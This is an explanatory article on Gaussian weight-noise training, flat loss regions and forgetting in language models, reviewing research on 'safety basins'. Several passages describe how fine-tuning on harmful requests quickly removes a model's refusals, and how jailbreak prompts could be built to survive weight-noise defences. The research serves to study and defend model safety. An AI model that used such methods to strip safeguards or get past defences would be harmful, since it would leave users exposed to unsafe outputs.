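# Training language models with Gaussian weight noise: flat regions, forgetting and safety after fine-tuning

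## What is a flat region, and why does it matter for fine-tuning?

Methods that train with Gaussian weight noise add small random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, to a neural network's weights at each training step. They aim to produce a network that still works when its weights change a little. Researchers describe such a network as sitting in a flat region. They have been interested in flat regions since the 1990s, when flat networks seemed to do better on new data. Flat regions now also matter for large language models because developers keep training finished models on further data, and each round changes the weights and can damage abilities the model already had.

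### Weights, loss and forgetting

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function has d adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ, where d is about 7 billion in a mid-sized model. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For language models it is usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

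Training lowers the loss using the gradient, a list of d slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. An optimiser (Adam is the best known) uses the gradient to change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of text.

Pre-training is the first and by far the longest stage of training, and it uses a huge and mixed collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on new and usually much smaller data, such as instructions paired with good answers. The fine-tuning loss does not reward the model for keeping its older abilities, and some of them get worse, which is called forgetting. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a small model of 127 million weights in the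 ordinary way and measured an NLL of 2.94 on web text of the kind it had learned from. After they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, its NLL on the web text was 3.49. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the right next token fell from about 5% to about 3%. Larger models can also lose their trained refusals of harmful requests.

### Curvature, and two ways to measure it

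If you plot the loss of a model with a single weight against that weight, the curve looks like a bowl near its lowest point. At a distance x from the bottom, the loss has risen by roughly ½hx², where h is the second derivative, or curvature. With h = 1, moving the weight by 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.005. With h = 100, the same move raises it by 0.5. Both bowls can have the same minimum loss, so you can't tell them apart by the final loss, only by how much the loss rises when the weight moves.

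A real model has d weights, and the curvature depends on the direction of the move. The Hessian, H, is the d × d matrix of second derivatives that holds all of these curvatures. For a small step δ away from θ, with g for the gradient,

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first term is the slope and the second is the curvature. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions along which the surface curves independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. In a flat region, nearly all the eigenvalues are small. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 billion billion entries, so in practice researchers study the surface by shifting the weights and measuring the loss again. The bowl is also a simplification. Chen and colleagues point out that pre-training stops before the gradient reaches zero, and that some directions still lead downhill, which is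 one reason fine-tuning can improve a model.

Average-case sharpness is the average rise in loss under random steps of a given size. Here the random step is Gaussian weight noise, a vector ε of d independent Gaussian numbers, one added to each weight, all with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Averaging L(θ + ε) over the noise gives the smoothed loss, and average-case sharpness is the smoothed loss minus the loss at θ. In the approximation above, the slope term averages to zero because noise points uphill as often as downhill, which leaves ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

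Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any step of length ρ or less can cause. At a minimum, it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a well-known alternative to noise training, aims to reduce this quantity.

A model can be flat by the average-case measure and very sharp by the worst-case one. For steps of the same length, the average case depends on the mean eigenvalue and the worst case on the maximum. Suppose a model has a million weights, with curvature 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others. The mean is then about 0.002, and the worst step does 500,000 times as much damage as a typical random step of equal length.

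### How far does random noise move a model?

Noise that looks negligible weight by weight adds up to a long step. Each entry of ε has an average square of σ², so the squared length of the whole vector averages σ²d, and the length itself is close to σ√d. For d = 7 billion and σ = 0.003,

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251.

Although each weight has moved by only a few thousandths, together these changes move the model a distance of 251 in weight space. This distance hardly varies from one draw of the noise to the next. Chen and colleagues give its variance as about one half when σ = 1, whatever the number of weights, so at σ = 0.003 the standard deviation is roughly 0.002. Adding Gaussian noise in high dimension is therefore very nearly the same as taking a step of fixed length in a random direction.

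The direction of the noise is nearly perpendicular to any other direction chosen beforehand. Along the steepest direction of the loss, for instance, the noise moves the weights by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ, typically about 0.003 out of a total distance of 251. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is around 1/√d, or 0.000012, so the angle is within about a thousandth of a degree of a right angle. A random step is spread over 7 billion directions, and almost none of it falls along the few that are steep. Chen and colleagues use the same fact to explain why random perturbations do not find the downhill directions either.

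### Why fine-tuning is a different kind of step

Fine-tuning also moves the weights, and the Euclidean distance between the weights before and after is called the tuning distance. Chen and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14 at one learning rate (the setting that scales the optimiser's steps) and by 0.25 at a lower one. An official version of the model with further tuning was 152 away. All of these distances are shorter than 251, the approximate length of the noise at σ = 0.003, but this does not guarantee that a model which survives the noise will also survive the fine-tuning.

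Length alone does not support that conclusion, because a fine-tuning step of length 3.14 lies entirely in one direction, while random noise of length 251 moves the weights only about 0.003 in that direction. Fine-tuning therefore moves them about a thousand times as far in that direction as the noise does. If the loss rises steeply there, testing the model with random noise would reveal almost nothing about the rise.

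The damage from fine-tuning depends on how far it moves the weights, in which direction, and how steeply the old loss rises in that direction. If the weights start at a minimum of the old loss, a step of length r in a direction with curvature c raises that loss by about ½cr². Doubling the distance quadruples the increase, and so does quadrupling the curvature.

Chen and colleagues found that the direction of a weight change made a large difference to its effect. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in several directions, rescaled each step to the length of random noise, and tracked the model's benchmark scores along each line. Towards the official further-tuned version, the scores behaved much as they did under random noise. Along the Alpaca direction, the region in which the model stayed safe was narrower. Along a direction taken from ten steps of training on harmful requests, safety collapsed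 quickly, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. In the worst direction they could find, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured.

The paper's argument for studying random noise rests on the conjecture that benign fine-tuning, because it is meant to improve the model, should do no more harm to existing abilities than a random step of the same length. This is plausible when the new data resemble the old, but less so otherwise, because a step that improves the model on new data may still harm its performance on the old. The flat region was also narrower along the Alpaca direction, which came from fine-tuning on quite ordinary instructions.

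If this picture is right, developers have two broad options. They can restrain fine-tuning, for example with a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn less from the new data. Or they can prepare the model beforehand, so that the loss rises more slowly in the directions fine-tuning is likely to move the weights. Training with weight noise is mainly a way to do the second, although developers can also add noise during fine-tuning.

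### From flat minima to GO

Weight noise is much older than language models. In the early 1990s Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, trained small networks while randomly disturbing each weight. They had analogue chips in mind, whose arithmetic is never exact. Their noise was uniform rather than Gaussian, so it had hard limits, and it was proportional to the size of each weight. They expanded the error mathematically and found that this noise penalises outputs that depend strongly on individual weights and adds a term that involves curvature. In a task that involved telling eyes from other parts of a face, accuracy on unseen pictures rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with noise of up to 40% of each weight. The networks also coped better when the experimenters deleted weights at random.

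Gaussian noise entered this research through information theory. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp observed that a weight that tolerates a lot of noise can be written down with few digits. They proposed learning a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value, and balancing the digits saved against the extra error caused by the noise. They hoped that a network with a short description would be less prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in its training data.

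Work on flat minima uses the same reasoning. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the term in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and developed the idea fully in *Flat Minima* (1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error hardly changes. Their algorithm looks for weights with a low error at the centre of as large a box as possible, without adding noise. The sides of the box show how far each weight can move before the outputs change noticeably, so a large box means that each weight can be specified with only a few digits. In one test with 200 noisy training points, the best possible classifier would have had an error rate of 9.27%. Ten networks with ordinary training had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that, while ten trained with the flat-minimum algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it.

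These were tiny networks. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to deeper ones to investigate why networks trained on large batches of data at each step did worse on new data than networks trained on small batches, though both fitted the training data about equally well. Across six networks for images and speech, the large-batch versions lost between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points of test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues measured worst-case sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss they could reach, and the large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. They suggested that the randomness of small batches pushes training out of narrow valleys. Even around the sharp solutions, however, the loss climbed steeply in only about 5% of the space, so the gap between worst-case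 and average-case sharpness was present in real networks.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* argues that most definitions of flatness cannot directly explain why deep networks generalise, or perform well on new data. In a network with rectifier units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply all the weights and offsets of one layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any output. This rescaling does change the curvature. The objection also applies to Gaussian noise, because noise with a fixed σ disturbs small weights proportionally more than large ones. A value of σ therefore means little when comparing models whose weights have very different scales.

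In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Chen and colleagues applied the average-case version of the idea to language models for a different purpose, which was to preserve old abilities through later training. Their method, the Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO), gives an ordinary optimiser such as Adam gradients computed from copies of the weights with Gaussian noise added. They used GO while pre-training a 127-million-weight model on web text, then switched the noise off and fine-tuned with plain Adam. Their results are therefore evidence about how pre-training affects later forgetting, but not about what noise would do during fine-tuning.

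## What happens to a language model when random noise is added to its weights?

Researchers can check whether a model sits in a flat region, without training it further, by adding noise to a copy of its weights, running the usual benchmarks, and repeating with more noise. At least two groups have done this on chat models with about seven billion weights. Both found that random noise does little harm to a model's refusals up to a point and then destroys them. The two groups disagree about how other abilities decline. Researchers also disagree about whether longer pre-training makes models more or less tolerant of noise.

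### The noise probe

Chen and colleagues draw a direction δ, a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. They multiply δ by a small number α, add the result to the weights, and score the model on a benchmark. They repeat this with the same δ and different values of α, then plot the score against α. Because the entries of δ have standard deviation 1, the added noise has standard deviation α, so α corresponds to σ, and the weights move a distance of about α√d.

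Each plot shows only one random direction in a space with billions of dimensions, but other random directions gave nearly identical curves. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result the "most-case" landscape.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse). All the models were chat versions, because a model fresh from pre-training can't hold the conversation these tests require. The plots rescale each benchmark so that 0 is the best score on the curve and 1 is the worst. This makes the widths of the curves easy to compare but hides the model's original score.

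### A floor and a cliff

In all three models, the curves are flat near the centre and then climb steeply to the worst possible score. Chen and colleagues call the flat part a basin. The basin for general knowledge was the widest. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide, and the coding basin was narrower. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than its general knowledge basin, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that Mistral would lose its refusals more easily in further training.

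They also infer from these widths that pre-training creates a wide basin of basic ability, and that later training creates smaller basins for mathematics, coding and safety inside it. This is only an inference, because they compared three finished chat models and did not test any of them before and after each stage of training.

The raw scores are more informative than the rescaled plots. These are the HumanEval scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with the approximate distance moved, taking d as 7 billion:

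| α | Distance moved | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

The coding score declines gradually as noise increases, then drops sharply. At a noise level of 0.003, which Chen and colleagues give as this model's basin size, it has already lost eight points. The other benchmark scores stay flat at first, but only over a short range. MMLU stays at 0.76 and GSM8K at 0.84 up to 0.0015, and the safety score stays at a perfect 1 up to 0.001.

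Larger models have wider basins. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found no real floor in the smallest, which has 0.5 billion weights. The 7-billion model had a clear one, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide when measured in α. The same α moves a larger model further, so the 32-billion model's basin is roughly four times as wide when measured in distance. Three models that take images as well as text showed the same pattern of floor and cliff. Their basins were widest for reading text in pictures and narrower for reasoning about charts and refusing harmful requests.

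### Testing the basin statistically

Chen and colleagues can't test every possible draw of the noise, so they estimate the average score from 100,000 random trials. They count the successes and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for the lowest true success rate compatible with that count, allowing a 1% chance of error. With this many trials and a success rate near 90%, the bound is only about a quarter of a percentage point below the observed rate.

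They apply the test to two definitions of a basin. The strict one counts a random direction as a success only if the benchmark score does not fall at all. The soft one counts each answer from a noisy model as a success if it is judged correct or safe, so it measures the average score under noise. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they report an average of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003 and use this number in their guarantee about fine-tuning. With an average of 0.9, the noisy model could still give unsafe answers to one harmful request in ten.

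The noise levels in the paper are inconsistent. The main text uses σ = 0.003 for this result, while the appendix on the test gives 0.03. The appendix also reports that more than 90% of directions pass the strict test at σ = 0.01 and more than 65% at 0.02. These figures are hard to reconcile with the raw scores, since the coding score reaches zero by 0.006 and even the safety score stays perfect only up to 0.001. Dividing the test's values by ten gives 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, which fit both the raw scores and the appendix's stated range of α for the strict test, which stops at 0.003. The most likely explanation is that the test's values are ten times too large, but Chen and colleagues do not confirm this.

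### Directions that are not random

Even 100,000 random draws will almost certainly miss a rare steep direction. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for the worst direction by taking gradient steps that raised the loss, rescaling the direction after each step to keep its length fixed. The immediate collapse already described for Qwen2.5-7B also occurred in Llama and Mistral. Chen and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples in image recognition, where a classifier can tolerate almost any random speckle in a picture but be fooled by a tiny, carefully chosen change.

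The fine-tuning directions described earlier fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences among them to how much the new data differ from the data the model was already trained on.

These curves extend well past the point where fine-tuning stops. The Alpaca run moved Qwen's weights only about one-eightieth as far as random noise does at σ = 0.003. A narrow curve in the fine-tuning direction means safety would fail early if training continued in a straight line, but it does not show that the run itself damaged safety.

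The result for harmful data also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the direction from ten steps of training on harmful requests destroyed every ability, and the model answered only with phrases like "Sure, here is". In the later version, only safety collapsed. The listed learning rate for this training fell from 0.00005 to 0.000001 between the two versions, and the tuning distance fell from 26.91 to 0.071. The lower learning rate may well explain why the result changed. If so, the direction of fine-tuning depends on both the training settings and the data, and a developer can't judge the risk from the dataset alone.

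### Does the flat floor come from the scoring?

A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong can miss gradual damage. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.7 and the second most likely token 0.2, and noise changes these to 0.5 and 0.3. The NLL on the correct token rises from 0.36 to 0.69. A model that always picks the most likely token will still produce the same answer, so its score does not change until another token becomes more likely than the correct one.

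The NLL rises smoothly under noise. Chen and colleagues show this for Qwen2.5-7B on a likelihood-based benchmark, and they give numbers for a 127-million-weight model that they trained in the ordinary way. Its NLL was 3.05 without noise, 3.07 at α = 0.005, 3.13 at 0.01, 3.29 at 0.015, 3.68 at 0.02 and 7.41 at 0.035. Even the smallest of these noise levels raises the loss slightly, so the region around the trained weights is shallow but not completely flat. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 quadruples the rise, from 0.02 to 0.08, as the curvature formula for average-case sharpness predicts. After that, the loss climbs faster than the formula predicts.

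Chen and colleagues accept that right-or-wrong scoring contributes to the basin's shape, but they argue that the basin also reflects stability in the meaning of the model's answers. To test this, they asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies of it for a plan to hack into a government database. Each model always picked the most likely token, so only the noise could make the answers differ. All nine copies refused, though their wording varied. One refused in general terms, for instance, and another offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

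So the noise was strong enough to change which tokens the model chose, and the safety score stayed steady even though the text changed. Still, the experiment used only one blatant request, and a grader that accepts any refusal as safe would miss smaller changes in the responses. The reported noise level of 0.01 is also one of the values that may be ten times too large. A similar check on mathematics would be better evidence, because differently worded solutions must reach the same number. A developer who tracks only benchmark scores could miss a steady loss of confidence in the right answers until the scores are about to drop.

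It is unclear why the floor is so wide. Chen and colleagues suggest that large models have many more weights than they need, so that many settings of the weights do the same job and may lie close together. They also observe that easier tests such as MMLU have wider basins than harder ones such as GPQA, a set of science questions. Both points are also compatible with the scoring explanation, since a model's answer is likely to beat the rival answers by a wider margin on easy questions.

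### The safety basin

In an earlier paper, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a basin in a language model's safety. They tested the chat models LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, scaling each layer's random noise to the length of its weight vector. A perturbation of 0.1 therefore moves every layer by 10% of its length, which largely avoids the problem of scale when comparing models at a fixed σ. They too found wider basins in larger models, so that finding does not depend on using the same σ for every weight.

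Peng and colleagues generated each noisy model's answers to 80 harmful AdvBench requests and measured the share that lacked stock refusal phrases. This share, the attack success rate, stayed close to that of the original model within a certain distance and rose almost abruptly beyond it. Counting keywords can mislead, since gibberish contains no refusal phrases and would count as a successful attack. It can also detect refusals where there are none. A pre-trained model with no safety training seemed to refuse some requests because it repeated the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. However, Peng and colleagues report that the noisy models still wrote fluent text when the attack success rate was high, and that the basin also appeared with a different grader and a different set of requests.

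The VISAGE score combines the width and depth of the basin into one number. It is the average gap between the worst possible attack rate, 100%, and the measured rate, over perturbations of up to half of each layer's length. LLaMA3 scored highest, followed by LLaMA2, Mistral and Vicuna. Without noise, the four models had similar attack rates, between 0.19% and 2.5% on the full set of 520 requests. The score is meant to warn how much safety a model might lose in fine-tuning.

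Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Peng and colleagues collected jailbreaks that worked on LLaMA2 and Vicuna, and found that slightly perturbing the weights made many of them fail. These prompts seem to exploit details of the exact weights that ordinary refusals don't depend on. Adding noise to the weights before each answer would be a crude defence, but an attacker could design prompts that work on several noisy copies at once.

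Chen and colleagues describe their basins as a departure from this work. They say Peng and colleagues found a gradual decline in performance because the benchmarks were based on log-likelihood. They leave out the safety result, which Peng and colleagues measured on generated answers and describe in their published abstract as a "sharp, step-like drop".

Only the results on general ability showed a gradual decline, and the log-likelihood explanation is doubtful even for those. Slides by Peng and colleagues show that the curve plots LLaMA2's accuracy on three MMLU subjects, with five worked examples in each prompt. Evaluators often get such answers by comparing the probabilities of the four options, which may be what Chen and colleagues mean. But accuracy is a count of right and wrong answers, so this scoring method does not guarantee a flat floor.

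The two groups also used different models and scaled the noise differently. Peng and colleagues took 20 steps across the range of perturbation, or one for about every 5% of a layer's length. With measurements this far apart, a narrow flat region around the original weights could be easy to miss.

### Does longer pre-training make models more or less tolerant of noise?

Chen and colleagues found that the basin of a 127-million-weight model gradually widened during pre-training on web text. They suggest that it could be worth continuing to train after the loss has stopped improving much, because the wider basin might protect the model in later fine-tuning.

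Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They compared published copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned in the same way on Anthropic-HH, a dataset used to teach helpful and harmless answers, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions. However, all the copies came from a single training run, so they differed in their final learning rate as well as in the amount of training data.

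To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise, scaled for each weight by the spread of its initial values, and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the NLL) on web text. At any fixed noise level, perplexity rose more in models trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

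The longer-trained models' NLL must also have risen by more, so the result does not depend on using perplexity as the measure. These models started with lower perplexity, and the same increase in NLL adds less to a low perplexity than to a high one, yet their perplexity rose by more.

The groups may disagree partly because they define tolerance differently. Springer and colleagues also plotted the perplexity of the noisy models themselves, and it first fell with longer training and then rose. Early on, the model improved faster than it became sensitive to noise. If a researcher measured the basin by how much noise it takes to push the loss above a fixed level, the basin could widen during this early period even though the same amount of noise raised the loss more than before.

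The amounts of training also differ. Chen and colleagues describe their training as eight times the compute-optimal amount, which is about 160 tokens per weight if the optimum is the usual 20. Springer and colleagues trained the 30-million-weight models they feature on about 130 to over 4,000 tokens per weight, so Chen and colleagues may have stopped before the problem appeared. This comparison is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues also report a run 7.5 times as long and do not make clear which run they used to track the basin. They also followed a single run, so the learning rate changed during training, as it did for OLMo-1B.

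Model size may also matter. Springer and colleagues found no drop in performance after fine-tuning in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. For OLMo-1B, the drop began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the threshold depends on that ratio, a 7-billion-weight model would not reach it until about 17 trillion tokens. Someone could test these explanations by training several models of one size for different lengths of time, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and reporting both the rise in loss under noise and the loss itself.

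### Predicting the result of fine-tuning

Noise tolerance may help predict how a particular fine-tuning run will turn out. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict this before the full run. It trains the model for 100 steps on the proposed data and records ten features of this short trial, including how much the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. A standard statistical model then predicts a score from these features and 14 features of the dataset, such as the share of near-duplicates.

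Luo and colleagues developed their method for predicting MMLU scores on more than 1,300 runs with Qwen2.5-7B. All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains two small matrices whose product is added to each. On 370 runs held back for testing, the typical error in the predicted score was 1.47 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for the best rival method. In their analysis, flatness and the stability of the loss influenced the predictions most.

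Much of what the tool predicts is probably forgetting, although Luo and colleagues do not describe it that way. Chen and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 76% for the same model before any noise or further training. In Luo and colleagues' test set, only 2.9% of the fine-tuned models scored above 70%, and fewer than half scored above 50%. The two groups may have run MMLU differently, but a gap this large suggests that most of the fine-tuning runs lowered the model's score.

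The tool gives weaker evidence about the flatness of the original model because it measures flatness after 100 steps of fine-tuning, so the result also depends on the new data and the learning rate. Flatness may also help predict the outcome without causing it. In one failing run with low flatness, Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed other optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers from the data. The MMLU score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%, but they made all these changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to flatness. The predictions were also less accurate for Llama-3-8B, with a typical error of 5.02 points, even though Luo and colleagues trained a separate predictor for it on 400 runs.

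## How does training with Gaussian weight noise work?

Ordinary training lowers the loss at a single setting of the weights. Training with Gaussian weight noise lowers the smoothed loss, which is the average loss over many noisy copies of those weights. In GO, the version developed by Chen and colleagues, the objective for a piece of training text x is

L_smooth(θ) = −E[log p(x | θ + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

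Here p(x | θ + ε) is the probability the noisy model gives to the text, E is the average over the noise, and N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large model, because it covers infinitely many noisy copies. Training only needs its gradient, though, and the noise doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

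∇E[L(θ + ε)] = E[∇L(θ + ε)].

The gradient at one noisy copy is therefore an unbiased estimate. It will be wrong in any single step, but the errors average out over many steps. Ordinary training relies on the same fact when it estimates the gradient from a small batch of text instead of the whole dataset.

### One training step

A step of GO goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of B training examples.
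2. For each example, draw a noise vector ε with a fresh random number for every weight.
3. Run the model on each example with the noisy weights θ + ε, and compute the gradient of the loss there.
4. Add up the gradients and pass the total to an ordinary optimiser, which updates the clean weights θ.

The optimiser can be Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. The noise does not remain in the weights after the step, so the finished model contains none.

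Suppose a model has one weight, x = 0.05, its loss is a bowl with constant curvature 100, and SGD uses a learning rate of 0.001. If the noise is +0.1, the noisy weight is 0.15 and the gradient there is 15, so the clean weight moves from 0.05 to 0.035. If the noise is −0.1, the noisy weight is −0.05 and the gradient there is −5, so the clean weight moves to 0.055. The average of the two results is 0.045, the same as SGD without noise. The noise makes the steps more erratic, but it changes their average only where the curvature varies.

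Removing each step's noise from the weights matters. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adding noise after each step. One adds fresh noise every time and leaves it there, so it accumulates. With σ = 0.01, the noise alone would move a weight by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 over 10,000 steps if gradient updates did not counteract it. The other adds fresh noise and subtracts the noise from the previous step. If you track the weights without their current noise, this is the same as GO with gradient descent, which computes the gradient at noisy weights and applies it to clean ones. In experiments ranging from toy problems to an image classifier, removing the old noise led to flatter solutions than leaving it in.

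### Why the average loss is lower in flat regions

The smoothed loss includes a penalty for curvature. In the expansion of the loss around θ, the slope term g·ε averages to zero, which leaves the curvature term, ½ εᵀHε. Written out, this is half the sum of H_ij ε_i ε_j over every pair of weights i and j. For two different weights, the product ε_i ε_j averages to zero because the two numbers are independent. For a weight paired with itself, ε_i² averages to σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, which gives

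E[L(θ + ε)] = L(θ) + (σ²/2) Tr(H) + higher-order terms.

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature. Lowering the smoothed loss is therefore roughly the same as lowering the ordinary loss plus a penalty on total curvature, and it doesn't require computing the Hessian.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked the formula on fine-tuned networks. They added Gaussian noise to the final weights 100 times, averaged the rise in loss, and compared it with a direct measurement of the trace. The two agreed to within 3%.

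The penalty can reverse the order of two minima. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With σ = 0.1, σ²/2 is 0.005, so the smoothed losses are

- sharp minimum: 0 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.5
- flat minimum: 0.1 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.105

The sharp minimum has the lower ordinary loss, but the flat one has the lower smoothed loss if σ is large enough. When σ is below about 0.045, the penalty is too small to make up for the 0.1 difference in ordinary loss, so the sharp minimum also has the lower smoothed loss.

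Choosing the flat minimum leaves the model's loss without noise 0.1 higher than it could have been. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that in pre-training, GO at first lowered the loss more slowly than Adam, then gradually narrowed the gap.

Orvieto and colleagues study how training gets from a sharp region to a flat one, using a loss surface shaped like a valley that widens. The simplest version has two weights, u and v, and the loss is ½u²v². The loss is zero wherever v = 0, so that line is the floor of the valley. The curvature across the floor is u², so the valley is narrow where u is large and flattest at u = 0.

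Start on the floor at u = 1 and v = 0. The gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent stays there. Now add noise to v only:

| Noise in v | Gradient for u | Gradient for v |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0 |

The noise moves the model slightly up either wall of the valley, both of which slope down towards the wider part. The gradients for v cancel on average, but those for u always point the same way, so u drifts towards zero over many steps. The model then reaches a flatter region with the same loss as before. Orvieto and colleagues prove a version of this for their surface. On that surface, gradient descent gets stuck, and training diverges if the noise is left in the weights.

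### When the curvature formula fails

The formula assumes that the curvature stays about the same over the distance the noise covers. For the 127-million-weight model that Chen and colleagues trained without noise, the formula becomes inaccurate above a noise level of about 0.01. Extrapolating from the rise in loss at 0.01 gives a rise of 0.98 at 0.035, but the measured rise was 4.36. GO used a noise level of 0.01, near the upper end of the range where the formula describes this model well. With stronger noise, GO would still lower the smoothed loss, but that loss would no longer be approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the trace.

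The loss also has to be smooth for the Hessian to predict the effect of noise. The function |x| has a sharp corner at zero and no curvature anywhere else, yet Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises its average at the corner from 0 to about 0.08. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong is a more extreme case, because its score is constant almost everywhere and then jumps. The average score under noise is still well defined, but the Hessian can't be used to estimate it. This is one reason to train on the likelihood of the text and use benchmarks only for testing.

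Even where the formula is accurate, a region with a small trace may not be flat. Curvatures of +100 in one direction and −100 in another add up to zero, the same trace as a completely flat surface. This can't happen at a minimum, where no curvature is negative, but pre-training usually stops before reaching one.

### Practical choices

#### How many noise draws?

Weight noise adds variation to the gradient, beyond that from sampling a batch. GO's algorithm draws separate noise for each example, so much of the extra variation cancels when the optimiser combines the gradients. If the whole batch shares one draw, every example runs on the same noisy weights, and a larger batch does little to reduce the extra variation.

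A separate noise draw for each example is hard to compute efficiently. Graphics processors are fast partly because they apply one weight matrix to many examples at once, which they can't do if each example has its own matrix. A compromise is to use one draw per processor, so a batch spread over eight processors gets eight draws.

The extra variation also makes Adam take smaller steps. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, and noise increases that size proportionally more than it increases the average. This might contribute to GO's slow start, though Chen and colleagues attribute that to the harder task of lowering the loss over a whole neighbourhood of weights.

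#### Memory and computing time

For a model with 7 billion weights, storing one noise vector at two bytes per number takes 14 gigabytes. The program can instead store the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program can add the noise, compute the gradient, then generate the same noise again and subtract it. The noise has to stay in the weights until the gradient is finished, because the backward pass, which computes the gradient layer by layer, also uses the weights. Adding and subtracting the noise in low-precision arithmetic leaves small rounding errors that could build up over a long run. Keeping a noise-free copy of the weights avoids this but uses more memory.

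Each GO step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, the same as ordinary training, plus time to generate the random numbers. SAM needs two forward and two backward passes per step.

#### How much noise?

If σ is too small, the penalty has almost no effect, and if it is too large, the model can't fit the data well. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this trade-off on a toy problem with 200 weights. Its method estimates the gradient using only loss values at pairs of noisy points and lowers the same smoothed loss as GO. More noise reduced the trace further but left a larger error in the loss.

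Chen and colleagues used σ = 0.01 and kept all other training settings the same as for Adam. Zhang, Li and Ju chose σ from 0.008, 0.01 and 0.012 based on accuracy on held-out data. They also tried raising σ gradually during training, which was no better than keeping it constant. These values may not suit other models, since the usable range of σ depends on how large the weights are.

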